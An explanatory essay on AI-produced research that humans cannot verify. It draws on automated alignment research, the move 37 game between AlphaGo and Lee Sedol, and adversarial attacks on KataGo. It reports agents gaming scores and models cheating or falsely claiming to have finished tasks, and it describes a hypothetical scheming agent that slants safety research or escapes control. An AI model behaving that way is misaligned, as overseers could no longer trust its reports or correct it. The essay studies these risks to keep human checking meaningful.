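# Alien science: AI research that humans cannot verify, and how to keep human checking meaningful

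## Research results that people cannot check

Alien science is AI-produced research whose ideas or arguments people cannot follow well enough to check. It matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a result, whether it is a theorem, a measuring instrument or an assurance that the next AI system is safe. Scientists have used computers for decades without inspecting every step. AI systems now also propose hypotheses, choose methods and write up conclusions, and it is less clear what counts as a human check on this work.

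In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released a study in which copies of Claude researched how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. In its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic warns under the heading "Alien science" that the ideas of automated researchers could become much harder to verify over time, or could be corrupted in ways that people find hard to catch.

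In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the study's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents' ideas remained understandable and drew on familiar material such as probability theory, information theory and checks of a model's consistency. They could understand and verify the solutions in far less time than they would have needed to propose them. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for outcomes, since such a reward gives an agent no reason to prefer ideas that people can follow.

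The researchers' reassurance carries some weight because they are specialists judging work in their own field, but it is an impression, and they give no timings to support it. Following a method that an agent has already produced is also easier than predicting what the agent will do. None of the researchers predicted the tricks their agents used to score higher without solving the problem.

### Four conditions under one name

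The word "alien" covers at least four conditions, which writers often fail to distinguish. A result is *unexpected* if people would not have thought of the idea, *illegible* if they cannot follow the argument, *unverifiable* if they cannot tell whether the result is correct, and *unexplained* if they can tell that it is correct but do not understand why. A result can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the rest.

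An idea can be unexpected but still easy to understand. Wen and colleagues single out as "alien" a method that their agents named Overlap Density. The weak teacher labels a set of training examples, some of them wrongly, and the method selects which labels to trust using the strong model's internal representation of each example. Each example is scored on whether its label is predictable from that representation, whether similar examples have the same label, whether it sits in a well-populated region, and whether the teacher was moderately unsure about it. The method adds up the four scores, keeps the better half of the examples and trains on those. A machine-learning researcher can follow this in a few minutes, and it is odd only in that nobody had thought to combine those signals.

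Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, use "alien" for this condition alone. They mean research directions that fit the existing literature but that no current community of researchers is likely to propose. To find some, they broke 16,068 papers on large language models into 273 recurring building blocks and trained two models on the result. One model scores coherence, which is how plausibly a set of blocks would occur together in a single paper. The other scores how near the set lies to the past work of existing authors, and the negative of that score is the set's unavailability. They then rank candidates by

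(1 − β) · z_C + β · z_U

where z_C and z_U are coherence and unavailability on a common scale, and β sets how far the search moves away from what people would propose anyway.

The most telling test by Artiles and colleagues used only data from before 2025. When they used the scores to select less than 1% of the possible combinations, they recovered combinations that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate of chance. For strictly novel combinations, with weight on unavailability, the figure was 3.24 times. Other researchers thus went on to publish some of these combinations in the ordinary way, and Artiles and colleagues remark that alien ideas may look obvious in hindsight. Whether work is "alien" in their sense is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can check it.

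A result can also be unreadable without being unexpected or in doubt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of code, far too long for any person to read. The proof is written in Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's checking program accepted it. The conclusion was expected, since Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

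Whether people can check a result also depends on their expertise, even when the argument is entirely human. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how Fields Medal winner Peter Scholze turned in 2020 to mathematicians who translate proofs into machine-checkable code, because no one else knew the area well enough to vouch for his argument. After half a year, they confirmed that the proof was correct.

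*The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) uses its title phrase mainly to mean research results that people cannot check. Carter, a computational biologist, fears that AI systems will state their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and in forms that suit other AI systems better than human investigators. He worries most that good discoveries will lie unused in a mass of output that no institution can parse, which is a different danger from relying on bad ones. He also holds that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, which is too strong if "interpret" means "explain". His own example of metformin counts against it. Doctors have prescribed that diabetes drug for some seventy years without a full account of how it works; they needed a claim clear enough to test in a trial.

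People may be unable to check a research result even when they understand every sentence of the report. Suppose that an AI system writes a report concluding that its successor is not *scheming*, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The report describes ordinary experiments in ordinary English, and a competent reader may follow all of it but still have no way of telling whether the conclusion is true. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and watch whether it does any. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as answers to tests of honesty, and then judge how much the substitutes reveal, a difficulty that a clearer report would not remove.

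For a result that is confirmed but unexplained, the best case comes from physics. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that an AI system found and that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing human designs. Physicists can compute the behaviour of each design by hand or with software that does not depend on the AI system. After half a year of analysis, Krenn and his collaborators still did not understand why the designs worked. (The confirmation here is a calculation. A working instrument would be stronger evidence, and would explain no more.)

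Some writers reserve the term "alien science" for results of this kind. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), which announces a review led by the computer scientist Hector Zenil, applies it to models, explanations and discoveries that work in practice but are difficult for people to understand. Zenil worries about a future choice between keeping science within human comprehension and letting machines go further. That choice arises only for results that somebody can confirm. A wider survey, *Quo Vadis?* (2026), cites Artiles and colleagues on the directions that research communities overlook, and warns that human cognitive limits could obstruct the assessment of machine-generated knowledge. Both points may well be right, but they concern different problems and call for different responses.

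People can check an unexpected idea like any other. An unaided reader cannot check an illegible argument, but sometimes another checker can. People can use an unexplained result within the range where they have confirmed it, though without an explanation it is hard to tell where that range ends. Only an unverifiable result gives people no reason at all to rely on it, and it may look more familiar than the others.

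### Two precedents, and what has changed

Mathematicians had a version of this argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand listed arrangements of regions. They then showed that it could not contain any of them, because a four-colouring of a smaller map would always yield a four-colouring of the whole. The computer did this second part.

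In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had gone through the proof of the four-color theorem from beginning to end, and that none could. Belief in the theorem therefore rested partly on the empirical claim that a machine had run correctly, similar to the claims physicists make about their apparatus. He concluded that either the theorem lacked a proof in the traditional sense or mathematicians had changed what they meant by "proof".

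Tymoczko's description seems right, but it is less clear that it gave anyone a reason to doubt the four color theorem. A person working through a thousand tedious cases also makes mistakes, and other people can repeat a computation with different programs on different machines. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant (software that checks a proof written as code, step by step) could verify in full. Tymoczko's point still applied, because people still had to trust a program, but this program was small and general, and many people had reason to examine it.

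A climate model or a simulation of colliding galaxies performs so many operations that nobody can trace how the output came from the input. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called such processes *epistemically opaque*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its result. In a 2009 paper, *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, he added that a process is *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of those elements. Opacity in both senses depends on the knower as well as the process. More patience or better notes may remove ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity.

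In both precedents, though, people supplied the ideas and understood the plan, and only the computer's execution of it was opaque. Appel and Haken explained their strategy in their paper, so readers knew that the computer had to check each entry on a list and why the theorem would follow from the results. A scientist who runs a simulation likewise chooses the equations and can say what they leave out.

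When the machine also chooses the ideas, a checker has no given plan to start from. The checker has to work out what the argument is, and which parts the conclusion depends on, before asking whether the argument holds. The checker also needs to know how the idea was selected. Suppose an agent tries hundreds of methods and reports the one with the best score. The checker cannot tell from the finished method alone whether it is good or scored well because of luck or a defect in the score.

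Carter sees the novelty earlier in the research process, in the choice of questions. Until now, he writes, human scientists decided what was worth studying. They mostly still do. In the Anthropic study, people picked the problem and the measure of success, and the agents picked the ideas. A human also posed the Riemann hypothesis. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage at which agents would also invent the measures of success, so a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relied on it. People could then no longer rely on having set the test themselves.

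Most scientists already depend on ideas they cannot follow. According to Spektrum, specialists in one branch of mathematics can often barely understand the summaries of papers in another. They rely on colleagues who can follow the work and who did not all learn their trade from the same source. When no person can follow a result, scientists need a substitute for those colleagues.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

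The kind of task limits how good the substitute can be. In 2024 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of the people behind the April study, proposed placing research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues build on it. A *crisp* task, such as proving a mathematical statement or writing code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A *fuzzy* task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, so assessing the output takes judgement and reasonable experts may differ.

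People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people get it right, and an AI system can learn from their answers. Problems arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

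The difference between uncertain judgement and systematically wrong judgement is easy to state with a little arithmetic. Let *m* reviewers each score a piece of research. Each makes an independent error with variance σ², and all share a bias *b*. The expected squared error of their average score is

b² + σ²/m.

Adding reviewers can make the second term as small as one likes, but it does not change the first. When a task is only fuzzy, *b* is close to zero, so a large panel is a good check. On a hard-to-supervise task, the panel converges on the wrong answer as it grows, and its increasing agreement looks like confirmation. An AI system that learns from the panel's approval will tend to learn its bias too.

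Even people who accept the distinction disagree about how much this threatens automated research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025. He is still hopeful because researchers have turned several parts of the field into measurable problems, and because a human-level automated researcher would produce work that human researchers can read, since it is in their own area of expertise.

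The second reason addresses a worry about legibility, but not the case of the readable safety report, where the experts follow everything and share a blind spot. A reader replying to Leike's post disputed the first reason, arguing that even tasks that look crisp contain many small judgements, such as what to plot or which pattern to flag as interesting, and that these run through the whole work and so cannot be inspected separately. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about automated tests of a model's behaviour, where somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read the transcripts. "Crisp" therefore describes a particular claim better than a whole project. The same paper may make a crisp claim that a method reached a certain score and a fuzzy claim that the score shows progress on safety.

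### When checking is easier than finding

Hope for human oversight rests largely on the idea that checking a result is easier than finding it, which is often true. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding those factors took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the product on paper in an hour. Similarly, a standard calculation can confirm the detector designs, which took an enormous search to find. The methods that Wen and colleagues found quick to verify are a looser example.

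In these cases the finder hands over an object, and a known procedure tests it. If either is missing, the advantage can disappear. A claim that something does not exist, such as a hidden flaw in a program, usually comes with no object to test. Finding one flaw would refute the claim, but a failed search does little to confirm it. Some checks also require work that the original author skipped. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, told Spektrum that translating a one-page textbook proof into code for a proof assistant takes days or even weeks, even when all the necessary definitions are already in place. AI systems can now do much of that translation, but the example shows that a short proof can take a long time to check.

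Some claims can be checked only with the same judgement that was needed to produce them. A reviewer assessing whether ten experiments show that a model is safe must weigh the experiments, just as the author did. If the author judged them badly for reasons that also affect reviewers, repeating the process will not reveal the error. Producing a plausible wrong answer may also take very little effort. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already produce compelling but false mathematical proofs.

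The table sorts four kinds of output by the checks that can be applied to them. The first three have real examples from AI systems. The fourth is a safety assessment of the kind Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to assemble as automation proceeds.

| Output | Formal proof | Test of results | AI-assisted review | Expert judgement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A theorem:** the Riemann hypothesis proof (Hindustan Times) | Reaches it. A machine checks every step. | Cannot settle it. Any number of confirmed cases leaves others open. | Can help people find the ideas in the proof. | Decides whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. |
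| **A training method:** Overlap Density (Wen and colleagues) | Out of reach. No theorem guarantees that it will work on another model. | Reaches it, on data and models that the agent could not use while developing it. | Can search the code for shortcuts and leaked answers. | Decides whether the score measures what people want. |
| **An instrument design:** the gravitational-wave detectors (Krenn and Champion) | Can cover parts of the mathematics, but not whether the model fits the real device. | Reaches it, by independent calculation first and then by building the instrument. | Can propose explanations of why the design works. | Decides whether the calculation leaves out anything that matters in practice. |
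| **A safety assessment:** the claim that the next AI system is not scheming (Bowkis and colleagues) | Out of reach for the claim as a whole. | Reaches the substitutes, such as honesty tests, but not the property itself. | Can find errors in the parts. Whether it can judge the whole is an open question. | Carries the final conclusion, on a task where that judgement may be systematically wrong. |

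## Move 37 and what the comparison with Go shows

The best-known case of experts misjudging a machine's good idea comes from Go. In this board game, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, it played black, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players knew this kind of move well, but AlphaGo played it further from the edge than usual.

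Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, assuming someone had entered the move wrongly, according to a viewer in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some onlookers suspected a glitch. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and had since advised its developers. He was puzzled too, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

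Lee spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply to move 37. Both sides used up their two hours and went into overtime, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), and Lee resigned after move 211. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until move 37 convinced him it was creative. In its summary of the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000.

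### How AlphaGo could choose the move

AlphaGo's published design explains how it could play a move that humans almost never would, even though it contained a model of human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat Fan. DeepMind retrained the system before it played Lee, so details may differ.

A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. AlphaGo needed a way to decide which moves to examine and to judge how good the resulting positions were.

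A *policy network* helped with the first task. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the expert's next move by giving every legal move a probability. On positions outside its training data, its top choice matched the expert's move 57% of the time. Google attributes the 1-in-10,000 figure only to "our data", but it presumably comes from a network of this kind. A good hit rate for the most likely move is only weak evidence that such small probabilities are accurate, so the figure is best read as "very unlikely".

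DeepMind then had a copy of the policy network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves from won games more probable and those from lost games less probable. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. From further self-play, DeepMind took 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained a *value network* on them to predict which side would win. The value network learned from the results of the games, without any human opinion of the moves.

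A *tree search* combines the networks. AlphaGo simulates many continuations of the game, and at each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) ∝ P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here *s* is the position and *a* a possible move. P is the probability that the original policy network, trained on human games, gives the move, and N is the number of simulations that have already tried it. Q is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached. Each evaluation combines the value network's prediction with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. When the search finishes, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

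Suppose that P is 0.3 for an obvious move and 0.0001 for a strange one. The obvious move starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large, but its bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. After about 3,000 tries the two bonuses are equal, and the search can turn to the strange move unless the obvious one has a clearly better Q. If the strange move then leads to positions that AlphaGo evaluates as good, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it. Human habit affects how soon AlphaGo examines a move, but it has less effect on which move AlphaGo plays as the search goes on.

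A program that never learned from human games may not need much search to find move 37. A participant in *what was so great about move 37* identifies himself as the main developer of KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any person. He reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The move was rare because of how people played Go, and finding it did not take exceptionally deep calculation.

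### What the analogy claims

People who cite move 37 in discussions of AI research usually do so to suggest that when experts disapprove of an idea from a sufficiently capable machine, their disapproval is weak evidence that the idea is bad. The best available judges thought the move was a mistake, and it turned out to be a good one. An article published by the Future of Life Institute goes further. It argues that when people think they have spotted an error by AlphaGo, we should strongly suspect that they are wrong, even if their reasons look sensible. It compares them to people who think they can see an exploitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

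How weak the evidence is depends on two quantities. If G means that an idea is good and D that experts disapprove of it, then

odds(G given D) = odds(G) × P(D given G) / P(D given not G).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts disapprove of 10% of good ideas and 60% of bad ones. If 95% of a player's moves are good, a move the experts dislike is still good about 76% of the time. If only 30% of a research system's ideas are good, an idea they dislike is good about 7% of the time. The experts are equally discerning in both cases, so the difference comes from how often each system is right.

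So the Institute's presumption depends mainly on AlphaGo's record, and the story of move 37 adds little support. Even the match against Lee was modest evidence of superiority, since a player of equal strength would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Stronger evidence came later, when a successor, AlphaGo Master, won a series against human players 60–0. An equal player would do that less than once in a quintillion attempts. Such a record is possible in Go because the rules are fixed and every game ends in a result anyone can read.

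### A result for the game, not for the move

A win is much stronger evidence about the player than about any one of its moves. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs' evaluations of the position hardly change around move 37. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game at the time, thought control passed back and forth several times before the endgame. He called only AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159 "brilliant". Those who thought move 37 was a blunder were wrong, but the move does not seem to have won the game either.

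Playing many games from that position, some with the move and some without, would test the move directly. The equivalent in research is to repeat an experiment with and without the new idea, which is often practical for a training method but rarely for a theory.

*Non-Obvious Alien AI Constructions* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses move 37 as the model for machine discoveries in general. It requires an "alien" solution to be optimal according to a function *h*, which measures the quality of every possible solution. The solution must also be one that humans could not conceive, far from any human solution, and unlikely to arise from human knowledge. Move 37 may not qualify, because other moves were about as good and Fan Hui understood it in ten seconds, which suggests that humans could have conceived it. The larger problem is how to choose *h*. In Go, a natural choice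 is the result of the game under perfect play, though nobody can compute it. For a theory or a safety argument, experts may not agree on what *h* should measure.

Carter points out that a stronger chess engine cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a more powerful scientific intelligence might change the concepts a science uses to describe the world. The old measure of success might then no longer apply.

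The comparison with Go works best for tasks with a clear measure of success. A formal proof can be checked more thoroughly than a game of Go, because a proof assistant checks every step and not just the final result. A training method can also be scored, though an agent may raise the score without solving the problem.

In other research, the result comes late, as it did for the physicists who believed in the aether, or waiting for it is unsafe, as it would be with an AI system that might be scheming. If reviewers of a safety assessment discount their own doubts because of move 37, they will have no equivalent of a Go game's final score to show them in time that they were wrong.

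### Failures behind a superhuman record

Three days after move 37, Lee had lost three games, and commentators were beginning to think he was losing the fourth. His move 78, a stone wedged into the centre of the board, turned the game around. The London Review of Books (2016) reported that it quickly became known as the "Touch of God". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo answered badly, when it estimated its own chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate collapsed only at move 87, after which AlphaGo played a run of very bad moves and eventually resigned.

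David Ormerod, who commented on the match for a Go website, suspected a known weakness of tree search. A program saves computation by neglecting continuations that seem irrelevant, and sometimes one of them matters. He suggested that the human-trained P, which AlphaGo overrode in choosing move 37, may have led it to neglect Lee's move 78. This was an outsider's conjecture, made before any analysis from DeepMind was available. But some observers thought AlphaGo's moves from 87 onwards looked like mistakes, and they were right, although under the Institute's presumption they should have doubted themselves.

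The attacks on KataGo are better evidence about a program's reliability than one lost game against a great player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These programs could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its internal workings.

The first attack caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it worked only under the scoring rules for computer Go. One of the researchers defended the result in a reply on the AI critic Gary Marcus's Substack, arguing that KataGo had trained only under those rules, but accepted that Go players would find it less interesting.

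The researchers then blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, whose method works under human rules too. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

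The attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but it plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. People could easily teach a novice to defend against the attack.

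KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with further versions of the ring attack. The table gives the main win rates.

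| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence (Wang and colleagues) | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence (Wang and colleagues) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions (Wang and colleagues) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training (Tseng and colleagues) | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
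| December 2023, more of the same training (Tseng and colleagues) | "Gift", a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above (Tseng and colleagues) | Ring, larger shape | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | Ring, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

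The defences have made attackers win less often than they did in 2022 against Go programs that search heavily, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks take too much computation to be practical. No later published defence appears to hold against new attackers, though one may have gone unnoticed.

Since the vision transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents that are as strong as it is and reason the same way may never reach the positions that would expose its error. If they are right, the kind of training that freed AlphaGo from human habits also leaves blind spots that a beginner would not have.

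Training can create such traps in ordinary research, even though nature does not adapt to a scientist's weak points. Training favours whatever earns an agent its reward, including exploiting a flaw in the score or a blind spot in the reviewer.

### When a result looks wrong, and when it looks brilliant

When an AI result looks wrong, a reviewer should first ask whether the objection rests on intuition or on specific steps that can be checked. KataGo's developer says that Go programs are furthest ahead of people in weighing many plausible moves whose advantages emerge slowly. They are weakest in sharp tactical sequences that must be worked out exactly, where professionals still sometimes outcalculate them. The objection to move 37 concerned the programs' strongest area and rested on a trained feeling that the stone did not belong there. An objection that a ring of stones is about to be captured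 is tactical, and anyone can confirm it by playing the moves out.

The same goes for research. If a reviewer finds that the test data also appeared in the training data, or that step 12 of a proof assumes the conclusion, past success does not excuse the error. But if the only objection is that nobody works this way, the reviewer has a reason to ask for a test, not yet to reject the result.

The objection may also rest on a wrong assumption about the system's goal. Later in game two, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a chance. But AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it will give up points for safety. The reviewer should therefore find out what the system was optimising. In Go this resolves the objection, since the only aim is to win, but in research, learning what the system was optimising may give the reviewer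 more reason to worry.

Sometimes competent reviewers are uneasy about a result but can find no specific error, and no test is available. The comparison with Go is not a reason for them to disregard their unease. People defer to AlphaGo because of its record at Go, and a research system usually has no comparable record on questions whose answers nobody has been able to score. Expert unease is poor evidence, but in these cases it may be among the best available.

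A result that looks brilliant calls for the same caution. If experts cannot tell a machine's good ideas from its bad ones, their approval is no more reliable than their disapproval. It is therefore inconsistent to cite move 37 to dismiss a result's critics and then cite the experts who admire it. Experts can also admire a result before they understand it. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that professionals were already copying AlphaGo's openings without fully knowing why they worked.

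The system's own confidence adds little evidence, given AlphaGo's 70% and KataGo's 99%. Agreement from a second AI system may not add much, since people have used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The brilliance of a result does justify the expense of a serious test, preferably by someone trying to make the result fail. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years to play and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw.

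## How relying on unchecked research could end in catastrophe

The flaw in KataGo went unnoticed for years but did little harm, because only games of Go were at stake. An unnoticed error in AI safety research could do far more harm. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe how such an error could lead a developer to release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it is safe. They consider a stage when AI systems do much of the *alignment research*, which is research into how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

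They picture AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates from all the evidence

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

If this probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2. The first agent in the series must not be scheming, and the hope is that each later step up in capability is small enough for the current agent to do the research that the next one requires. The assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research, because the assessment of Agent N+2 will depend on that research.

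Developers would rely on unchecked research mainly for speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that AI labour may greatly accelerate the development of more capable systems. If safety work still has to wait for a small number of human experts, it will probably not be done in time.

Suppose the assessment of Agent 5 puts the risk of scheming at 1 in 4,000, but the agent is scheming. The developer deploys it, and it can now slant the research behind the assessment of Agent 6. According to Carlsmith, a scheming system might also try to copy itself out of the developer's control or manipulate people. If Agent 5 were capable enough to succeed, people might no longer be able to correct the mistake once they found it.

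### Why no AI has to intend harm

In this story Agent 5 is scheming, but Agent 4, which helped to assess it, need not be. Bowkis and colleagues argue that Agent 4 and the human reviewers can still produce a convincing but wrong assessment, even if Agent 4 does its work as well as its training allows and the reviewers check that work carefully.

They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. One is sabotage of the research by an agent that is already scheming. The other is open failure, in which people and agents know they have not found a way to align the next system. Open failure would be a setback, but the developer could still withhold the system because, unlike with an undetected error, it would know about the problem.

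The distinction affects which safeguards help. Proof that Agent 4 is not scheming would rule out sabotage by Agent 4 but would not show that its research is right. Under Bowkis and colleagues' definition of scheming, an agent can even cheat to raise its score without scheming, as long as it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An undetected error can also lead to sabotage one generation later, as it does with Agent 5.

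### How much of the research AI systems already do

Bowkis and colleagues outline an early and a late stage of automation. In the early stage, agents improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people choose the targets and assemble the safety assessment. In the late stage, agents invent new lines of research and increasingly write the assessments, while people act like a funding body reading its grant holders' reports.

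Published figures suggest that Anthropic is in the early stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

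Research as a whole has sped up less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report states that AI assistance has made the company's AI research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Both estimates can be right because one person's output is different from a whole laboratory's progress.

Agents have done best where people set the goal. In the April study of weak teachers and strong models, two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

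The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made an unproductive choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Its best model in April 2026 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. However, Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and another copy of Claude judged the suggestions. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

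AI systems also supply evidence about the safety of other AI systems. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes *automated auditing*, in which one model tries to get the tested model to misbehave and a third model grades the outcome. He calls it very imperfect but the best measure of alignment his company has.

### Why errors in a single result may escape notice

If an agent learns its reviewers' biases from their approval, those reviewers are likely to miss the resulting errors when they check its work. Other reviewers with the same training are likely to miss them too.

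Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on coding tasks that had no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. The testers could count these failures because they knew in advance that any claim of success was false. On an open research question, nobody knows in advance whether such a claim is false.

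Human research contains errors too, so AI research should be compared with human work of the same kind. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find.

The problem starts when training mainly removes the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in all. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The same reviewers now find only 9. The number of errors they find has fallen by 82%, but the actual number has fallen by only half, and 90% of the remaining errors are subtle.

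Agents may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might not think to check the file name. Such mistakes are often easy to correct once noticed, and reviewers can learn to look for them, so this problem may shrink with experience. Less obvious leaks would be harder to eliminate. Models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the style of a test might reveal that it is a test.

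Some results may also be alien science in the strict sense, because their arguments rest on rules of thumb that a system learned from more data than anyone could read. This is more likely in research on systems far beyond human ability than in the work of the first automated researchers.

The remaining two reasons concern the research as a whole. Agents can write far more papers than people can, which pressures reviewers to work quickly and gives each safety assessment more evidence to cover. The agents also share training data, methods and often the same underlying model, so they are more likely to make the same errors.

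Bowkis and colleagues give these as reasons to expect a problem, but do not measure its size. They also give less space to the advantages of automation. For example, Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times, which is seldom affordable with human researchers. Replication would remove many chance errors, but it would not correct a false assumption shared by every copy of the model.

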